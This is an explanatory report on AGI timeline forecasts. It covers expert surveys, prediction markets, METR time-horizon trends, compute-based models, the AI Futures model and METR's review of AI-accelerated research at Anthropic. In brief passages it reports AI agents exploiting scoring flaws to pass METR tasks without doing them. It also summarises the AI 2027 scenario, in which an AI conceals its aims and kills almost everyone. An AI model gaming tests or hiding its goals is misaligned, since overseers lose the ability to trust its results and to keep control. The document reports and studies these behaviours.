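Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has put the same questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. This makes it easier to tell whether forecasts differ because of who answers or because of how the questions are worded. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. The institute plans to continue the panel until 2028.

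Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked about AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote gives a different definition, which could be easier or harder to meet. It requires "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of tasks and sets no limit on cost.

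Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Neither 2050 nor 2047 is a plain median date, because both leave out the 20% of cases in which there is no such agreement before 2100. Putting those cases back gives roughly:

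- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional median is therefore in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since it multiplies the median answers to two questions that different people may have answered, but it is more comparable to Metaculus's figure than 2050 is. The two groups also differ over whether AGI will come at all. In February 2025 the Metaculus crowd assigned less than 2% probability to dates after 2199.

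The institute asks about panelists' agreement because a vote can settle the question, whereas nobody could check its definition directly. That would require testing one system on most of the tasks in every office occupation. But the forecast then depends on both whether AGI will exist and whether most experts will say so. Experts who still argue over whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies may take years to agree about its successors, so they could agree well after the capability arrives. There will also be no panel to vote in 2050 unless the institute extends LEAP by decades.

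This kind of question is easy to misreport, and the institute did so in 2025. It had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would pick each scenario as closest to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute's report first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid, would also answer 23%. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that the share will exceed half.

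### What the public expects

The institute gives AGI dates only for its experts and superforecasters, but it also gives the public's answer to a related question. It asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

In the panel's first three surveys, too, the public expected less than the experts on 71% of the comparable questions. The gap may be growing, since superforecasters and experts both raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040 between mid-2025 and spring 2026, while the public barely changed its own.

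These members of the public are not typical poll respondents, since many took an especially active part in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the country's population, which can correct for things like age but not for how much they enjoy making forecasts. If they follow the news more closely than most people, the typical American's dates could be later still. Those dates could also be earlier, because a respondent with no fixed idea of AGI may think of a chatbot and answer that AGI is already here.

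### Reading a price as a probability

A prediction market replaces the scoring formula with money. On Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, and a "No" share pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 30% likely expects to profit by buying Yes at 14 cents. Buying Yes pushes its price up, and buying No pushes it down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and the site displays it as a probability, which was 14% in May 2026.

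The exchange Kalshi had a similar contract. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed its prices in April 2026 as 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The two exchanges' prices for nearly the same event were within one percentage point of each other, as expected when traders can buy on whichever exchange is cheaper.

Over longer periods, the price stops being a good guide to what traders believe. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and a contract pays $1 in seven years if AGI has arrived by then. A trader who thinks this is 50% likely expects the contract to pay 50 cents on average. She could have the same 50 cents in seven years by putting 0.50 / 1.05⁷, or about 36 cents, in the bank today, so she should pay no more than that for the contract. Anyone who reads the price as a probability would conclude that she thinks AGI is 36% likely to arrive by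 then.

The No share is also worth 36 cents to her. Because a Yes and a No together cost $1, she would buy No only if Yes cost more than 64 cents. At any price between 36 and 64 cents she has no reason to trade. The market price can therefore be higher or lower than the probability traders believe. If every trader thinks an event is 2% likely, a No share is worth 0.98 / 1.05⁷, or about 70 cents. Nobody gains by buying No once Yes is below 30 cents, so the market could put the event at 30% for years.

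At the same rate of interest, anyone who puts the chance between about 33% and 53% has no reason to trade at Kalshi's 44%. This range is narrower if the exchange pays interest on money held in open bets, or if traders expect the price to move soon and plan to sell. If AGI makes people very rich or kills them, a dollar won by betting on it is worth less to them than a dollar today, which is another reason not to buy Yes.

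### Who trades, and on what

Few people bet on AGI. By June 2026, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, 504 traders had traded a total of $78,000 on the Polymarket contract, an average of about $155 each. Trading in a market on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of that month had reached $3.15 million. With so little money at stake on AGI, a single enthusiast can move the price, and professionals have little reason to correct it.

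The criteria are a bigger problem, because both contracts depend on whether OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. They would not resolve to Yes if Google built a system that does every job on Earth, but they could if OpenAI made the announcement about a system that few outsiders would accept as AGI. Greg Brockman's vague remark about AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra shows that the outcome could depend on how one sentence is interpreted. The 44% is a forecast of OpenAI's public statements, which its lawyers and marketing staff can influence as much as its researchers.

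Some of those people could also trade. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that AI companies are trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and that bets on the release of one OpenAI model came to nearly $10 million. Insiders make a price more accurate, at least for events a few weeks away that somebody has already planned. They also drive away outsiders, who don't want to bet against people who know the answer. There is probably no inside information about a date in the 2030s, since OpenAI's staff don't know when or whether they will make the announcement.

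## Extending measured trends

Unlike a market price, a forecast made by extending a measured trend has to show each step behind it. The forecaster chooses a measure of what AI can do, fits a curve to its past growth, decides what level would count as AGI, and finds the date when the curve reaches it. The data don't determine that level, and for the best-known measure, the choice of level can move the date by ten years.

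### How METR measures a time horizon

That measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. The research organisation METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which uses 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a particular type of file from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

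METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, recording over 800 attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Each AI then made about eight attempts at every task. AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and the researchers choose h and β to match the AI's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, and it is typically four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

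A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

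The measure is attractive because it puts very different tasks on one scale. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. It also points out that the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for AI, which can fail at simple spatial reasoning yet quickly finish some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

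### How fast horizons have doubled

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which amounts to assuming a constant doubling time, and got 207 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time |
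|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (about 6½ months) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (about 4 months) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (about 3 months) |

The 89-day figure is the least secure because it rests on few models, and the same calculation gave 109 days on METR's older set of tasks. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing this table. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. Doubling times of four and seven months are reasonable fast and slow cases.

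Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and later leading models passed through this easier range, so part of the rapid growth since 2023 required relatively little improvement in ability.

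But growth has continued since that period. In METR's January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one doubling in less than four months.

### From a horizon to a date

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. The calculation is simple:

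months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target length / current length)

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Reaching a work month of 167 hours would take log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings. That is 14 months (to July 2027) if the horizon doubles every four months, or 24 months (to May 2028) if it doubles every seven. Reaching a work year of 2,000 hours would take 7 doublings from 16 hours, which gives September 2028 at the faster rate or June 2030 at the slower one.

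The 16 hours has an uncertainty interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and the model's 80% horizon was only 3 hours 6 minutes. Starting from each of these gives:

| Starting horizon | Months to a work month (4- or 7-month doubling) | Months to a work year (4- or 7-month doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 14 or 24 | 28 or 49 |
| 8.5 hours (low end) | 17 or 30 | 32 or 55 |
| 55 hours (high end) | 6 or 11 | 21 or 36 |
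| 3 hours 6 minutes (80% success) | 23 or 40 | 37 or 65 |

The interval is wide because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The measurements can be too high or too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) found by March that her January forecast of horizons had been too low.

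Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. An AI can sometimes pass a task without doing it by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so METR's staff review suspicious runs by hand. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours under a third rule. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is 18 months of progress at the fast rate or 32 months at the slow one. A single figure for such a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

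### What length of task would be AGI

Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their target task length because new employees often start to be useful after about that long, and because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a system better than most experts at any month-long task could start companies and make scientific discoveries. But Ngo meant all kinds of knowledge work, while Kwa and colleagues make clear that they are forecasting month-long software tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, extends METR's trend lines to tasks that take a workday, a week, a month and a year, and also cautions that the resulting dates don't predict when AI will replace products. There is no particular reason for AGI to arrive just as AI reaches one of these task lengths.

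Extending the time-horizon trend may not give a date for AGI. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to half. If AGI means an AI that can do everything a person can, however long the task takes, its success rate would not fall to half at any length. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that such an AI's time horizon could be infinite, and a time horizon that doubles every few months never becomes infinite, so the trend gives no date for AGI defined this way.

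A forecaster who accepts a finite target still has to decide how reliable the AI must be, whom to compare it with and which kinds of work to include. The cost of each decision in extra waiting time is easy to calculate:

| Stricter requirement | Horizon must be longer by | Extra months (4- or 7-month doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| A work year instead of a work month | 12 times | 14 or 25 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 5 times | 9 or 16 |
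| Comparison with someone who already knows the project | 5 to 18 times | 9–17 or 16–29 |
| A kind of work where horizons are 100 times shorter | 100 times | 27 or 47 |

METR's testers are unfamiliar with each task, so their times can overstate how long an insider would need. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to do some of METR's own programming jobs as the staff who maintained the software. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A 16-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only one to three hours of an experienced employee's work.

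The factor of 100 is hypothetical but plausible. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential growth in other areas too, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the horizons were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AGI is defined as covering most or all mental work, its arrival date depends on the slowest areas.

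At the fast rate, the lenient target of a month-long software task at 50% reliability is reached in mid-2027. A stricter target could require a year-long task, 80% reliability, comparison with an insider (say ten times faster) and competence in an area where horizons are 100 times shorter. Reaching it takes about 19 doublings from 16 hours, which gives late 2032 at the fast rate and August 2037 at the slow rate. Multiplying the factors assumes that they don't overlap, and they probably do to some extent, but a better measurement of Mythos Preview would not close the gap between the lenient and strict dates.

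Reliability could add far more. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus mainly complains that 50% success is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending the curve through Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. That is a guess far outside what METR can measure, but it shows how little we can infer from a 16-hour horizon about work where mistakes have serious consequences.

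### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, both for this reason and because he considers the sample of human testers small and biased. Biased timings would undermine the results less than he suggests, because if every human time were wrong by the same factor, the horizons would shift but the doubling time would stay the same. The tidiness of the tasks is a stronger objection, although Kwa and colleagues found that AI improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks in their set.

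Evidence from real work became available in late 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from Google and OpenAI on their own research tasks to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the usual extrapolations imply.

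Growth looks stronger on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could manage at a success rate of only 23% more than doubled in seven months. Naam's evidence therefore weakens claims about what AI can do reliably today more than it weakens the claim of exponential growth.

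METR's newer results support the same conclusion. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

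METR has also tried a measure in dollars, called the "expenditure horizon." The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, while people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain. A forecast that extended this measure instead of the time horizon would start from a much less impressive level of AI performance.

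### Benchmark scores and computing power

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, so it covers more than software and doesn't depend on timing how long people take to do tasks. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, compared with 167 in software engineering for Claude Fable 5.1. The scores rank the models, but no score corresponds to being able to do a job, so a forecaster who extrapolates the trend to 200 can't say whether a system at 200 would be AGI.

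One way around this is to convert the index into time horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The conversion has all the problems of time horizons, and for the newest models it relies on a relationship that nobody has been able to check beyond METR's longest tasks.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measures the effort put into AI rather than what the AI can do. It is useful for forecasting because companies plan their data centres years ahead. To estimate how much compute would produce AGI, a forecaster also needs a theory, such as a comparison with the human brain, and estimates based on different theories vary widely.

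Growth in training compute also shows how a trend can end. Kwa and colleagues cite a finding that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Eight more years at that rate would have multiplied compute by about 300 million. At a constant price per unit of compute, a training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would now cost $300 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

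### Whether growth will slow

Time horizons have shown no sign of levelling off, but this is weaker evidence of continued growth than it seems, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. Past data can't show where the curve will bend, so a forecaster has to look at what drives the growth.

Money is the most obvious constraint on these trends. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated attempts at tasks, could expand rapidly while it took up a small share of companies' computing budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. New data centres also need electricity, and power stations and grid connections can take years to build. The supply of human writing to train on is also finite.

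The main reply is that AI now helps to improve AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR carried out a review inside Anthropic and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, they would double every two months instead of every four, and would reach a work month in seven months instead of 14.

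Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends on budgets that can't keep growing this fast. Outsiders can't settle the question because, as Mother Jones reports, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors.

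METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to the trend continuing over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the review and has little confidence in that conclusion. The conclusion gives some support for extending the trend through 2027 and almost none for extending it to the 2030s, when the trend would reach the stricter targets.

Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of data, since a model can generate its own training data by attempting problems. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It works much less well for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to appear. Progress could therefore slow on work that needs judgement while time horizons on software tasks kept doubling.

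## Building a model of the path to AGI

A model of the path to AGI is meant to include the causes of progress, such as computing power, better algorithms and AI's own contribution to research, so that the forecast changes when one of them changes. A trend line only extends past progress. Each cause in a model requires assumptions, so it helps to start with a model that has almost none.

### A base rate

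Researchers have been trying to build thinking machines since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, and in 70 years they have not produced AGI by any demanding definition. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn such a run of failures into a probability. Suppose that success has the same chance every year, and that at the outset every value of that chance from 0% to 100% seems equally plausible. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is then

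P = m / (n + m + 1)

For the nine years to the end of 2035, this gives 9 / (70 + 9 + 1), or about 11%. The probability reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097.

The answer depends heavily on where the count starts. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gives 9/24, or 38%. Counting from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her notes on what a mechanical computer could do, gives 5%.

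The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so a year now arguably contains many more attempts. If researchers do as much work in the next nine years as in the past 70, n and m are equal when measured in work, and the chance of AGI in those nine years is almost 50%. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried many such choices in a 2021 report. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

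The formula uses no facts about current AI, but it is still a useful starting point. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 should be able to name the evidence that raised their estimate from around 10%.

### Computing power as the main input

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy, 2020) estimates when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It uses four inputs: the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, how fast better algorithms reduce that amount, the falling price of compute, and the most that anyone would spend. In the model, transformative AI becomes possible once the compute that somebody will pay for reaches the amount required.

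Cotra took the model's first input from biology, assuming that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly 10⁹ seconds, so a human lifetime of learning comes to about 10²⁴ calculations. Her highest anchor was about 10⁴¹ calculations, an estimate of the total done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She put most of the weight on estimates between these two, which were based on the computation needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size. The model gave a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

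Companies have since used well over 10²⁴ calculations to train single models without getting transformative AI, which counts against the lowest anchor. But Cotra's assumption about algorithms was too pessimistic. She had the required compute halving every two to three years, while researchers at Epoch AI later estimated about eight months for language models. A millionfold reduction takes 20 halvings, or 50 years at the midpoint of Cotra's range and about 13 years at Epoch's rate. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median forecast to about 2040.

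Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added a feedback loop. Its central assumption was that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10³⁶ calculations to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and 10³² to train AI that can do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. Between those two points, AI does more and more of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up progress. With these inputs, AI went from doing a fifth of tasks to doing all of them in about three years, finishing around 2040.

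The largest training runs of 2025 used a few times 10²⁶ calculations, or very roughly 10²⁹ after adjusting for better algorithms. That is a thousandth of what Davidson's model required for AI to automate the first fifth of cognitive work. If AI is already speeding up AI research as much as METR now believes, his requirement was probably too high. The feedback loop in his model has held up better than its numerical estimates.

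### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, centres its forecasts on the same loop. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025), is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company whose AI takes over programming in early 2027, then research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. China steals one of the models. In one ending, the company races ahead, and the AI, which has concealed its aims, kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though a small committee ends up with enormous power.

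The group's forecasts now come from a mathematical model. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a tenth of the calculations, effective compute rises tenfold. More effective compute produces more capable AI, and the model marks three milestones on the way up:

- the automated coder, for which a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding;
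- the superhuman AI researcher, for which a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI;
- top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Only TED-AI would count as AGI under the usual definitions.

In this loop, AI helps engineers write code faster, so researchers can run experiments sooner and find better algorithms, which raise effective compute and produce better AI. The need for computers weakens the loop, because a researcher who codes ten times faster may still wait a week for a training run. So does the need to choose which experiments are worth running, a skill the modellers call research taste. Since August the model has also included the time it takes to train a new system before better algorithms have any effect, which makes very sudden acceleration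 less likely.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the next doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and on paper the pace becomes infinite within four years. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI keeps improving. Forecasters who differ only on this ratio can therefore make completely different predictions about the 2030s.

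### Three ways to place the first milestone

To forecast a date, the modellers need a figure for how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Nobody can measure this, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to estimate it.

The original method extends the trend in METR's time horizons to a target length. Choosing that length, like defining AGI, is a matter of judgement. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

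The group now prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. The third method uses AI companies' revenue, which is easier to observe than uplift but also depends on prices and competition, so it tracks coding ability less closely.

With Kokotajlo's settings, all three methods give similar dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each method without knowing what the others gave.

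### How one input moves the date

The group also offers a simple version of the uplift method with only three inputs. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the forecaster subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for an automated coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

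| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | early 2030 |
| Uplift today of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.04x | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 32x needed | 25 | September 2028 |

How much AI helps today should be the easiest input to observe, but the choice of estimate moves the date by two and a half years. The 4x uplift comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The 1.04x uplift comes from an experiment by METR (2026) on open-source programmers. In early 2025, METR had found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the later study, programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, which correspond to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both of these later results were uncertain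 enough to be consistent with no speed-up.

Neither source gives a reliable figure. METR believes that its result is too low, because programmers who gain most from AI were less willing to take part or to submit tasks that they might have to do without it. The staff surveys' figures are probably too high. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier survey at Anthropic, and noted that people are bad at judging their own speed-up. Self-reports were quite unreliable in METR's first study.

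A constant bias matters less for the doubling time. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. After subtracting 1 from each, the increase is twelvefold, or one doubling every two months. The modellers lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model at the time, was unusually far above Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

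### The forecasts up to August

The group published new forecasts in April, August and November of 2026. The median dates, or the nearest thing the authors gave, moved as follows:

| Milestone and forecaster | Start of 2026 | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | |
| Automated coder, Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | |
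| Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | | | end of 2028 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland | | | about 2030 | 2027 |
| TED-AI, all authors | | about 1.5 years earlier | | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The April change came mostly from time horizons. New models had stayed on the faster trend seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. In August the group described its dates as only slightly earlier than before.

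The medians don't show how unsure some forecasters were. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070. They use the same model, so the difference comes from their inputs and how much they trust the model. The August forecasts also assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a forecaster who expects regulation or a voluntary pause should give later dates.

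### METR's review of Anthropic

The November change came mostly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

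The review estimates Anthropic's pace in October 2026 at roughly twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

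The result depends on how one analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that these models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

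The current speed-up is more certain than METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. An acceleration can also have causes other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Around the same time, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

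Staff report large productivity gains from AI, but these reports are hard to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. The ratings could also be accurate without contradicting the much lower figure for the company. If AI makes 60% of a research project 12 times faster and the rest no faster, the whole project takes 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 of the original time, so it is only about 2.2 times faster.

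METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version of the review. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had submitted about 100 pages, and the cuts included its analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but he still thinks they were the right decision.

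The company's worry about helping competitors is plausible, but the cuts leave outsiders with a published trend in benchmark scores and force them to trust METR for most of the rest. METR deserves some trust, because it has no obvious interest in a high figure and some of its staff had not expected substantial acceleration. But it also admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

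### Anthropic's lower figures

Anthropic had earlier given the public a more modest account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

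METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more, according to thezvi. Infobae reports that the documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7x, and that METR's 1.9x is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not released.

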